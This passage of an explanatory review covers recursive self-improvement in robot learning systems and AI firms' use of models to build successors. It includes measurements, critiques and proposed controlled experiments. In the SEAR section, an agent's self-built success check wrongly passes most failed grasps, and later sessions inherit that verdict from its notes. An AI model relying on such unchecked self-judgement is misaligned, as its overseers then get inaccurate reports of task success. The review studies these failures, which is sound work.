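Human knowledge also helps explain why HARBOR outperformed Eureka. With the same language model and time limit, HARBOR's policy stacked three simulated cubes in 88.5 per cent of attempts, while Eureka's never succeeded. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to rules of thumb supplied in advance, which led HARBOR to divide the reward into stages, each given only after the previous stage was complete. On a real robot, HARBOR's policy succeeded in 5 of 10 trials.

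### When reusable tools pay for themselves

Robot experiments use up robot time, human attention, computing and hardware. In tests by Luo and colleagues where GPT-6 Astra controlled a humanoid robot, the model's reasoning took up about 90 per cent of each run, and one manipulation trial lasted over an hour. On other robots, overheating motors and protective stops ended some trials early.

ENPIRE's reset routines and success checks save human attention, but people first have to help build them. Luo and colleagues give a condition for when such an investment pays off:

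(s₁ − m₁) + (s₂ − m₂) + … > C₀

Here *C₀* is the setup cost, *sᵢ* is the saving from the *i*-th use, and *mᵢ* is the upkeep for that use. The sum stops when a change of task, scene or robot makes the tool obsolete.

Suppose an engineer spends 30 hours building a reset routine and a success check for a robot arm that grasps mugs. Each later search then needs five fewer hours of human attention but one hour of upkeep, such as recalibrating the cameras. This saves a net four hours per search, so the lab recovers the initial 30 hours with the eighth search, when the total saved reaches 32 hours. If the lab replaces the gripper after six searches and the tools stop working, it has saved only 24 hours, six fewer than the engineer spent building them.

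The condition has to hold separately for each resource. If the automatic reset is slower than a person, the same tools save human time but use more robot time, however long they are in use. *Serve Now or Improve Later?* (2026) measured a similar trade-off in software agents that build tools for later requests. Building and reusing tools cut token costs by 74 per cent but raised the time graphics processors were busy by 86 per cent.

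The comparison also has to hold the quality of the results constant. *AgentEvolver* (2026), a report on another software agent, uses a simpler version of the condition that assumes comparable results and the same saving with each use. It measures the saving per use but gives no break-even point, because the full development cost and the number of future uses are unknown. Luo and colleagues also found no estimate of the payback period in the robot studies they reviewed.

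An improver's lessons have to meet the same condition. The agents would have carried out the pin-insertion search anyway, so their summary mainly required extra tokens to write and read. Even a small saving in robot time could justify those tokens, but measuring the saving would require the missing run without the summary.

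## PhysEvo, ASPIRE and robot software that stores its repairs

ENPIRE's agents could change how a robot's networks train. Other systems leave every network frozen and change only the harness. A robot can still improve this way, because its behaviour also depends on the networks' input and on how the software uses their output. If an arm keeps dropping mugs because its wrist camera can't see the rim, a stored instruction to look from the side first may fix the problem without training.

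In an experiment in *EvoTER* (2026), an agent succeeded at 53.6 per cent of robot tasks with an empty skill library and 80.4 per cent with skills built from earlier attempts. Its model and tools were the same in both cases.

### How ASPIRE repairs a program

In *ASPIRE*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write a Python program for each task. The program calls ready-made functions that find objects, plan movements and control the arm. When the program fails, the agent works out why from a record of every function call, with its inputs, its outputs and the camera images from just before and after.

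In one case, a simulated robot had to pick up a radio from a table but never got close enough. The record showed that the robot located the radio correctly, but the navigation planner then returned errors. The program was sending the robot to a spot within about 20 centimetres of the table, where the planner's collision rules did not allow it to stand. The agent rewrote the program to try approaching the radio from other directions, and the robot picked it up.

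ASPIRE then stored a general lesson instead of the radio program. The lesson was to try approaching from another side if planning errors recur near an obstacle. Each library entry describes the signs of a failure, when the repair applies and what to do, sometimes with a sketch of the code. Before an entry is added, a second agent uses it to attempt the original task, and a coordinator accepts the entry only if that agent also succeeds.

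In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), Lu and colleagues let the agent debug on 15 layouts of each short task in the main tests, with up to three replays per layout, then tested the finished program on 50 other layouts. The detailed records and the repairs they made possible raised average success from 14 to 62 per cent, and a wider search over alternative programs raised it to 72 per cent.

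### What the library adds on unfamiliar tasks

Those scores include debugging on the task itself. To measure what the library contributes, Lu and colleagues had ASPIRE collect skills on up to 90 tasks and then write programs for ten longer ones. Each longer task had two variants, with objects moved or the goal changed. ASPIRE had one try at each program and could not debug it.

| Tasks used to build the library | Average success on the long tasks |
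|---|---|
| None (empty library) | 4.7% |
| 25 | 13.7% |
| 50 | 21.5% |
| 90 | 30.5% |

This is close to a frozen-knowledge control, because the model and the functions stayed the same and only the lessons changed. It falls short of R1 because the agent used the lessons to write robot programs rather than to write learning procedures.

The gain was also uneven. With the full library, success rose on nine of the 20 task variants, stayed at zero on nine and fell on two. On one task with soup and tomato sauce, success fell from 78 per cent with no library to 2 per cent with skills from 50 tasks, then rose to 70 per cent with the full library. Misleading library entries could have caused the drop, or the agent may have just written a bad program, since each score comes from a single program. Each average therefore covers only 20 programs, although it includes 1,000 attempts.

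These tests used Claude Opus 4.6. With Claude Opus 5.5 and debugging allowed, ASPIRE reached 97.9 per cent on the long tasks. The newer model also reached 99 per cent on a set of short tasks after starting with an empty library, so stored repairs could add almost nothing. A library may therefore matter most where the model is weak or debugging takes a lot of resources, as it does on a real robot.

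### From a simulated arm to a two-armed robot

Lu and colleagues took three skills learned on a simulated Franka arm and gave them to an agent programming a real two-armed robot, which had different control functions. The agent debugged one program with the relevant skill and one without it. The table shows how many of 20 test trials succeeded and how many millions of tokens the agent used.

| Task | Success without the skill | Success with it | Tokens without | Tokens with |
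|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| Lift a soda can | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 61.9 | 6.6 |
| Open and push a drawer | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 334.9 | 81.7 |

The skills made debugging more efficient on all three tasks, even though the robot's body and software had changed. But each result comes from a single debugging session, and another session might produce a better or worse program. The researchers also selected skills that matched the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent could find the right ones in a large library.

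GPT-6 Astra later learned to solve a Rubik's Cube on the same robot, with a person resetting the scene between attempts. Over three attempts, the average time per completed face turn fell from about 17 minutes to 3. The attempts included 3, 5 and 25 turns, so part of the drop may be because the time spent inspecting the cube was spread over more turns.

### PhysEvo edits its own diagnostic tools

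ASPIRE adds to what its agent knows, but people designed the tools the agent uses to diagnose failures. *PhysEvo* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can edit its diagnostic tools too. The system uses one frozen model, GPT-6 Astra, in two roles. The task agent looks through the robot's cameras and chooses each movement. The meta-agent studies failed attempts and revises the task agent's tools and skills, and it can also revise its own tools.

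In a simulated packing task, the box kept ending up out of reach. The meta-agent investigated with a review tool it had built in an earlier round, which lines up camera images, arm positions and the task agent's decisions. It found that the wrist or gripper had caught the box's raised flaps and pushed the box away. The meta-agent added an instruction to lift the arm clear of the flaps before turning, and the next version of the task agent avoided the problem.

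Here a tool from one round of improvement helped with a repair in another, as recursion requires. But the meta-agent might have found the cause without the tool, so the case doesn't show that the tool made it better at making improvements.

Tian and colleagues tested PhysEvo on 42 simulated tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark, with five layouts per task that it had not used for revisions. It succeeded 62.0 per cent of the time. RoboDawn, the best published reference in their comparison, also uses GPT-6 Astra and succeeded 47.2 per cent of the time. These averages give equal weight to five categories of task. Counting every task equally lowers PhysEvo's score to 58.6 per cent.

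Memory tasks account for 9.3 points of PhysEvo's 14.8-point lead over RoboDawn. PhysEvo solved all of them, while RoboDawn solved 53.3 per cent. The two systems tied on long tasks, and PhysEvo did slightly worse on generalisation. They also differ in their tools and preparation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of self-editing.

A control experiment with a fixed improver could test whether the meta-agent benefits from editing its own diagnostic tools. In the control, the meta-agent would repair the task agent as before but keep its original tools throughout. Both versions would need the same starting harness, practice tasks and total budget, including the effort spent building tools. If the self-editing version did better on the unused layouts, that would be evidence that the editing had helped. With 210 independent attempts per version, the test could reliably detect a difference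 of about 13 points, and detecting a smaller benefit would require more attempts.

### What 21 successes in 25 trials can show

Tian and colleagues then moved the harness to a real arm, where the meta-agent kept revising the skills. The arm succeeded in 21 of 25 trials, or 84 per cent. It succeeded in all five trials each of stacking blocks, stacking bowls and placing pens in a holder, and in three of five each of pouring and writing "PhysEvo".

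A standard 95 per cent interval for a success rate, the Wilson interval, is

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of trials and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.84 and *n* = 25, this gives 0.795 ± 0.141, or about 65 to 94 per cent. The result therefore fits a robot that fails one time in three as well as one that fails one time in 16. For pouring alone, three successes in five give an interval from 23 to 88 per cent.

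More trials would narrow the interval but would not show that the arm had improved, because there is no success rate from before the revisions. It is also unclear whether the skills stayed fixed during the 25 trials. If they changed, the 84 per cent figure is an average over several versions of the system.

Small tests can mislead a self-improving system as well as a reader. PhysEvo normally controls the arm by setting its joint angles. In a comparison on one task, with two attempts per method, this scored 100 out of 100, while setting the hand's position scored 40. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) compared the two methods on the same benchmark with a different harness, and there using joint angles lowered success from 15.6 to 9.7 per cent. Both results may be right for their own harnesses, but two attempts are weak evidence for a choice that affects 42 tasks.

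### 123 rounds without reaching the goal

Even a repair that passes a good test may not help with the whole task. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) ran a skill-writing system for 123 rounds over several weeks. Its main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a simulated fridge. The agent could rewrite skills and install new models. The system tested its changes by replaying recorded failures, and for some changes it also compared the old and new versions in fresh scenes. Dozens of changes passed, but the robot never completed the task.

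The agent did make some useful discoveries. When it learned that the condiments were out of view, it requested a model for choosing viewpoints, found a bug in the planner and built a working search skill. But the task has about 15 steps, and more than half of the attempts failed at the first. A repair to a later step therefore had little effect on the final result:

ΔS = π × Δp × c

Here *ΔS* is the rise in overall success, *π* the chance of reaching the repaired step, *Δp* the rise in that step's success rate and *c* the chance of completing the remaining steps after it succeeds. Suppose a repair raises grasping success from 40 to 80 per cent, but only 5 per cent of attempts reach the grasp and only 10 per cent of successful grasps lead to a finished task. Overall success then rises by 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.10, or 0.2 percentage points. In 100 test attempts, the robot would try the grasp only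 about five times, so the improver would also learn little about it.

Almost all the accepted changes were to perception, where the task usually failed. The robot's vision models could find shelves but not tell which one was on top. The agent wrote more and more geometric rules to make up for this, until one skill had 33 adjustable thresholds in about 3,000 lines of code. A vision-language model correctly identified the top shelf in all four recorded views that Wang tried, but the agent considered that type of model only after a person suggested it. The agent then installed new models, but the robot's programs never called them.

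The stored history also misled the agent. The harness wrongly tested some requests for new models as robot code and recorded them as failed attempts. The agent read these records and stopped pursuing ideas that had never been tried. People made 113 repairs to the harness during the project, about twice the number of agent changes that the system accepted.

This was a single run without a control, and Wang changed the language model partway through. It shows that local gains can fail to improve overall performance, but not how often this happens. ASPIRE partly avoids the problem by checking lessons against the whole original task, but that check gives an improver little guidance while every attempt still fails.

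### When stored experience gets in the way

A repair can also be correct in one situation and harmful in another. *HexaShell* (2026) describes a toast-making skill that included advice against passing slices between the robot's arms. In three cluttered layouts, the agent followed the advice and dropped a slice. Without the skill, it passed the slices across and succeeded.

In *MC-EvoBench*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's experience carries over from one Minecraft task to another. The agent practised on some tasks, and the researchers then reset everything except its stored experience. Experience from related tasks lowered the average share of stages completed from 32 to 20 per cent in a test with wooden tools, and from 15 to 5 per cent with stone tools. In a third test, with different kinds of wood, it made no difference.

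Unrelated experience gave even lower scores on both tool tests, 16 and 2.5 per cent. The related lessons may therefore not have been the problem, since any stored material might distract the agent. But Song and colleagues used only five runs per condition, and all their reported confidence intervals include zero, so the apparent harm could be due to chance. Agents in the benchmark also rarely got past the first crafting steps, so lessons about later steps had little opportunity to help.

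*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) gives more encouraging results. Experience from basic tasks substantially improved agents' performance on unfamiliar advanced tasks, although additional experience did not consistently improve it further.

### Thinking time that simulators leave out

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports the humanoid trials in which GPT-6 Astra's reasoning took up about 90 per cent of each run. A simulator hides this delay because its world pauses while the model reasons, and most benchmarks limit the number of movement steps, not the time. In one RoboDojo task, for example, the robot must pick an object off a conveyor belt, but the simulated belt stops until the model decides what to do.

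GPT-6 Astra reached 81.9 per cent on RoboDojo when it had demonstrations to study and up to ten times the usual number of steps. That was well above PhysEvo's score and about three times Astra's own success rate at the standard step limit, but an attempt took more than three hours on average. On real robots, without demonstrations, it succeeded in 17 of 18 trials at picking and placing rigid objects but in none of 11 at inserting a plug. In a prototype benchmark from the same researchers, where time does not pause while the model decides what to do, its observations could be out of date before it acted.

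Improvement also takes longer to measure when decisions are slow. At an hour per attempt, distinguishing a success rate of 70 per cent from one of 80 would take about 600 hours, or 25 days of continuous robot time. PhysEvo has this delay on every attempt because it consults the model before each short movement. On ASPIRE's shorter tasks, a finished program runs without further reasoning by the coding agent, so most of the reasoning happens once, during debugging. Storing a repair as a program can therefore save robot time even if written advice would work just as well.

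## AI systems that help build their successors

PhysEvo could revise its skills and diagnostic tools, but not GPT-6 Astra, the language model that did its reasoning. AI companies can revise such models, and they now use each one to help build the next. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the sudden popularity of the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to an Anthropic report on how much of this work its model Claude already does.

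Human researchers take part in all of this work, so it can meet only the loosest definition of recursive self-improvement, in which a whole company improves itself. Even under that definition, a model has to help make its successor better, and that help has to make the successor more useful for building the next model. There is good evidence that current models help and that newer ones help more, but much less evidence that the earlier help caused the later improvement.

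### A one per cent saving at Google

An early documented case is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It has Gemini models propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. Google applied it to code that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's own training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split the multiplication into smaller pieces, which made that code 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

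The total fell so little because the code accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. Amdahl's law describes this limit. If a share *p* of a job becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ( (1 − p) + p/k )

Engineers can easily check the contribution by timing the same calculation before and after the change. But it only makes training cheaper, and nobody has shown that it made the next Gemini better at finding such savings.

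### Counting code at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports much larger changes.

| Measure | Earlier | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, in May |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 1× | 8×, in the second quarter |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by Claude | About 26%, six months before | 76%, in May |
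| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3×, in May 2025 | About 52×, in April |

Engineers still set the goals and review the results, which the share of code written by Claude does not reflect. That share also does not measure how much Claude contributes to the next model, because a one-line change to a training setting can matter more than thousands of lines for an internal dashboard.

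Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, but the company would never have spent that time on it, so the fixes didn't save four years of labour.

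By Amdahl's law, if coding takes half of a researcher's week and becomes eight times faster, the whole week's work gets done only about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude produces code faster than people can review it.

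Outside Anthropic, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. A new AI model isn't an ordinary software release, so the same ratio may not apply at Anthropic. But eight times as much code could easily come with a far smaller increase in the pace of model development.

Staff estimates are not much better evidence. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including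 meetings, four times as fast. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report because of the survey's sample size and framing.

Benzinga (2026) reported that by August, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The company had become less confident in this estimate because its models were reaching the maximum scores on the tests it relied on.

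### Experiments that Claude ran

The last row of the table comes from a small version of a research loop. Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

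METR ran a similar test with much better starting code. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers had cut the training time of a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent.

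METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement takes about $2,500 of human labour, though it considers this figure very uncertain. It then calculated an "expenditure horizon" for each model, the budget at which the model and a person achieve the same improvement. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and people achieved more than the models on larger budgets.

A frontier company's training code is probably more like the speedrun than like Anthropic's test, because skilled engineers have already spent years on it. But AlphaEvolve found a 23 per cent improvement in code that Google had strong reason to optimise.

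Anthropic's agents have also carried out an open-ended project, on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

(result − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak supervisor)

If a weak supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model could reach 80 per cent, a method that reaches 75 per cent has recovered three quarters of the gap. In the study, two researchers recovered 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, recovered 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The comparison is uneven because the agents worked for the equivalent of about 20 working weeks and the researchers for about two, although the agents' time was cheap.

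People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The imperfect transfer is a serious limitation for recursive self-improvement, because a discovery on a small model helps a successor only if it still works at full size.

How well a model decides what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had started on an unproductive detour and asked various Claude models what they would have done instead. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 in 51 per cent of cases, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, in 64 per cent.

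In these cases, the researchers had chosen a poor next step. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Newer models seem to have better research judgement than older ones, but the test doesn't show that theirs is better than researchers'.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates the share of research tasks that the company's agents finish on their own, which is a more informative measure than lines of code. The success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of tasks writing code to run finished models.

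Naam uses such workplace data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. Anthropic cites a METR benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, had a 50 per cent success rate on software tasks that take people 12 hours. In October, OpenAI's agents were still just short of 50 per cent on tasks a fraction of that length. Benchmark tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks. But the success rate on OpenAI's own tasks doubled in seven months, so Naam's argument is stronger against forecasts of imminent full automation than against the claim that AI's role is growing quickly.

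OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. To keep the agents for three months, researchers said they would give up a median of 30 per cent of their team's computing or 40 per cent of its staff. The answers suggest that researchers value the agents, but spending on them can rise without speeding up progress.

The company describes this as tracking indicators of RSI, which it defines as AI accelerating the development of future AI systems. A coding assistant that saved AI researchers time would meet that definition even if the assistant itself never improved.

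### What pretraining loss measures

If AI is speeding up AI research, the models themselves should be getting better faster. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* offered a direct measure of this, the company's record of *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. For a test text of *N* tokens, the loss is

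L = −(1/N) × [ ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N ]

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 50 per cent, the loss would be 0.69. "Perplexity" is the same measure on another scale, e^L.

OpenAI tests its models on part of its own codebase that it excludes from their training. Their loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability they typically gave the correct token rose from about 37 to 47 per cent.

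*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra and Denain (2026), fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This is strong evidence that OpenAI's pretraining suddenly got much better, but it doesn't show why. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. It also says that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. That is the company's most direct claim to an early form of RSI, but OpenAI gives no figure for how much those contributions lowered the loss.

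gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes an explanation that requires no help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and used computing power that had become available in the meantime.

The slow years before 2026 support this account, but they also make the sevenfold figure less dramatic. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had little advantage over GPT-4 in loss, although it came out almost three years later. Users would have noticed an enormous difference, because OpenAI had improved its models mainly through training after pretraining, especially training to reason, and loss doesn't capture those gains. Overall progress has therefore accelerated by much less than seven times.

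The measurement may also have affected the shape of the curve. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later fall look steeper. Training on more code would also lower the loss on a test made of code, without necessarily making a model better at anything else.

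Companies can compare their models if they use the same test. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with the same tokens, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and stressed that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning.

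### Is Anthropic really moving twice as fast?

METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The review used an index that combines benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

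This is better evidence than any count of code because it measures progress from one model to the next. METR also estimated that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

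But the public can't check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, argued in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that their expectations biased their finding.

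The best rival explanation is that Anthropic's progress sped up because of reasoning training rather than coding agents. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may just have got the same benefit from reasoning training later.

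Epoch AI, a research group, also found that AI capabilities began improving faster around the time reasoning models appeared. One of its four measures, which uses tasks that models attempt without outside tools and with only five tries, showed no acceleration. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data fit quite well with a jump at Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress at about 1.6 times the earlier rate. If that reading is right, AI's help would explain less of the change.

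None of these alternatives rules out a large contribution from AI, and METR has seen evidence that its critics have not. But a benchmark curve alone can't show how much AI contributed, because a better training method would bend the curve the same way whether a person or Claude had thought of it. The index also covers only tasks that are easy to score, so METR acknowledges that it may overstate real progress.

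### Companies founded to pursue RSI

Some newer organisations say RSI is their goal. Richard Socher's startup, Recursive Superintelligence, wants to automate the whole research process, but its published result with a small chat model does not meet Socher's own definition of RSI.

Researchers at Sakana AI, a Tokyo company with an RSI Lab, helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its experiments included a control in which the improver stayed fixed, so it remains better evidence of recursion than anything the large companies have published. Sakana also developed The AI Scientist, which writes machine learning papers. In 2025, one of three papers by a later version scored well enough in peer review to be accepted at an ICLR workshop, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned. The paper showed that AI can complete a piece of research, but it did not improve The AI Scientist.

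Weco AI's AIDE² came closest to testing the missing step, but its evolved agent only tied with the engineers' agent as an improver.

### Will people remain the bottleneck?

Sceptics can accept that AI speeds up parts of research and still doubt that it will take over the rest. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in November 2026 that the gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks is widening. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence, and they expect people and organisations to determine how quickly AI affects society.

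The published results fit their account fairly well. The most impressive ones, such as the 52-fold speed-up and the recovered performance gap, come from problems where people had decided in advance how to score the results. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents do much better at monitoring training runs than at most other work.

Anthropic replies that most progress in AI is incremental. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If Claude can do nearly all of this incremental work, each researcher can direct far more of it, even if Claude never becomes good at judging which problems matter. Anthropic also expects Claude's judgement to improve, as other skills have.

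This reply is a convincing argument for a large speed-up, but a less convincing one for full automation. If choosing research directions takes 5 per cent of the work and AI makes the other 95 per cent instantaneous, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to 20 times until AI can choose directions too. The computing time needed for experiments may keep the speed-up below that.

Anthropic describes three possible futures along these lines:

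- **A stall:** Progress levels off because judgement cannot be trained by scaling, or because chips and energy run short. Today's models still change the economy as they spread.
- **Compounding efficiency:** AI does most of the development work while people set directions and judge results.
- **Full RSI:** AI systems design and build their own successors, and computing power largely determines the pace.

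Anthropic considers the stall unlikely and thinks its evidence supports the second future, but it doesn't think full recursive self-improvement is inevitable. Kapoor and colleagues' claim about society could be true in any of the three futures, because a laboratory can speed up long before hospitals or governments do.

### What outsiders would need to see

Companies publish little about their efforts to build self-improving AI. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), an article in TIME, described an October report on these efforts as a rare look. Public tests are also becoming less useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

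A company could measure how much AI helps by randomly assigning some research projects to go without agents for a few weeks, then comparing finished results instead of lines of code. To trace the effect on models, it could record which training improvements came from AI and which from people, and how much each one lowered the loss with the same data and computing power. Even a rough breakdown would be more informative about RSI than the sevenfold figure.

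Testing whether AI's contributions make the next model better at improving AI would take a further experiment. A company could train two small models with equal budgets, one using all recent improvements and one without those that AI had contributed. Both models would then work on the same new research problems, such as speeding up another training program. If the model with AI's improvements did better, those improvements would have made it a better AI researcher.

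The NanoGPT test already does the second half of this experiment by giving different models the same research problem. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5, but people and AI both worked on the newer model, so the result can't be credited to AI. Separating their contributions would be difficult, because people often refine ideas that a model suggested, and results from small models may not hold at full scale.

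Companies are unlikely to publish their training improvements. An independent reviewer could inspect the improvements privately and publish only the size of their effect. But the METR assessment shows that this works only if the company agrees beforehand not to redact that number or the evidence needed to judge it.

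## Faulty judges and outdated safeguards

Self-improvement can carry a judge's mistakes into what a robot learns later. It can also weaken safeguards that engineers tested only on the robot's previous version.

### One bad check and 699 attempts

In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents that write control programs for robots and keep a library of code and notes between tasks. In one experiment in simulation, the agents practised without instructions or an outside judge, so each had to build its own check for success.

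One agent, running on Claude Opus 5, calibrated its check on 16 episodes. Only three were failures, and nothing had moved in any of them, so the sample couldn't show whether the check would recognise an object put down in the wrong place. The check later passed 699 attempts, 91 per cent of them wrongly. The robot stopped after a pass, so those 637 failed attempts ended without another try at the grasp. The agent saved the verdict in its notes as a fact, and every later session inherited it.

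That run ended with a success rate of 4.6 per cent. Two runs with the same set-up but without the check reached 15.5 and 23.6 per cent. The check may not explain the whole gap, because identical runs in this study sometimes ended far apart. But the hundreds of attempts that stopped too early show one way it did harm.

No network trained on these verdicts, so the error spread only through the notes and the stopping rule. In a system that trains on its own successes, it would also enter the training data. Suppose a robot arm succeeds in a share *p* of its grasps, and the judge passes a share *t* of the real successes and a share *f* of the failures. The share of failures among the recordings kept as successes is then

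f(1 − p) / ( f(1 − p) + tp )

Suppose a judge passes 77 per cent of successes and 23 per cent of failures. If the arm succeeds in 100 of 1,000 grasps, the judge passes 77 successes and 207 failures, so 73 per cent of the grasps it passes are failures. Training on those failures teaches the policy to repeat the faulty motions. If the arm succeeds in 900 grasps, the judge passes 693 successes and 23 failures, so only 3 per cent of the grasps it passes are failures.

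A mediocre judge is therefore most harmful when the robot is learning a new skill, but it may also become less reliable as the robot improves. Luo and colleagues point out that a sensor that detects lifting is adequate while the arm mostly misses the object, but it won't detect when a more capable policy makes the arm squeeze the object hard enough to damage it.

### How accurate robot judges are

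The judge in that example is about as accurate as the best one in a large comparison. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 vision-language models could judge whether robots had succeeded, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures that a judge identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50.

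The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. The judges did fairly well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, but much worse when it depended on contact. None scored above 0.60 on judging the assembly of small parts. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl stays empty, but Gemma-4-31B described the apple as inside it. Navasardyan and colleagues read this model's reasoning informally and concluded that it tends to assume success when the evidence is unclear.

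The comparison did not include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better. The judges also used only images, although four of the sources had recorded force or sound. A force sensor in the gripper might resolve some cases that the cameras could not.

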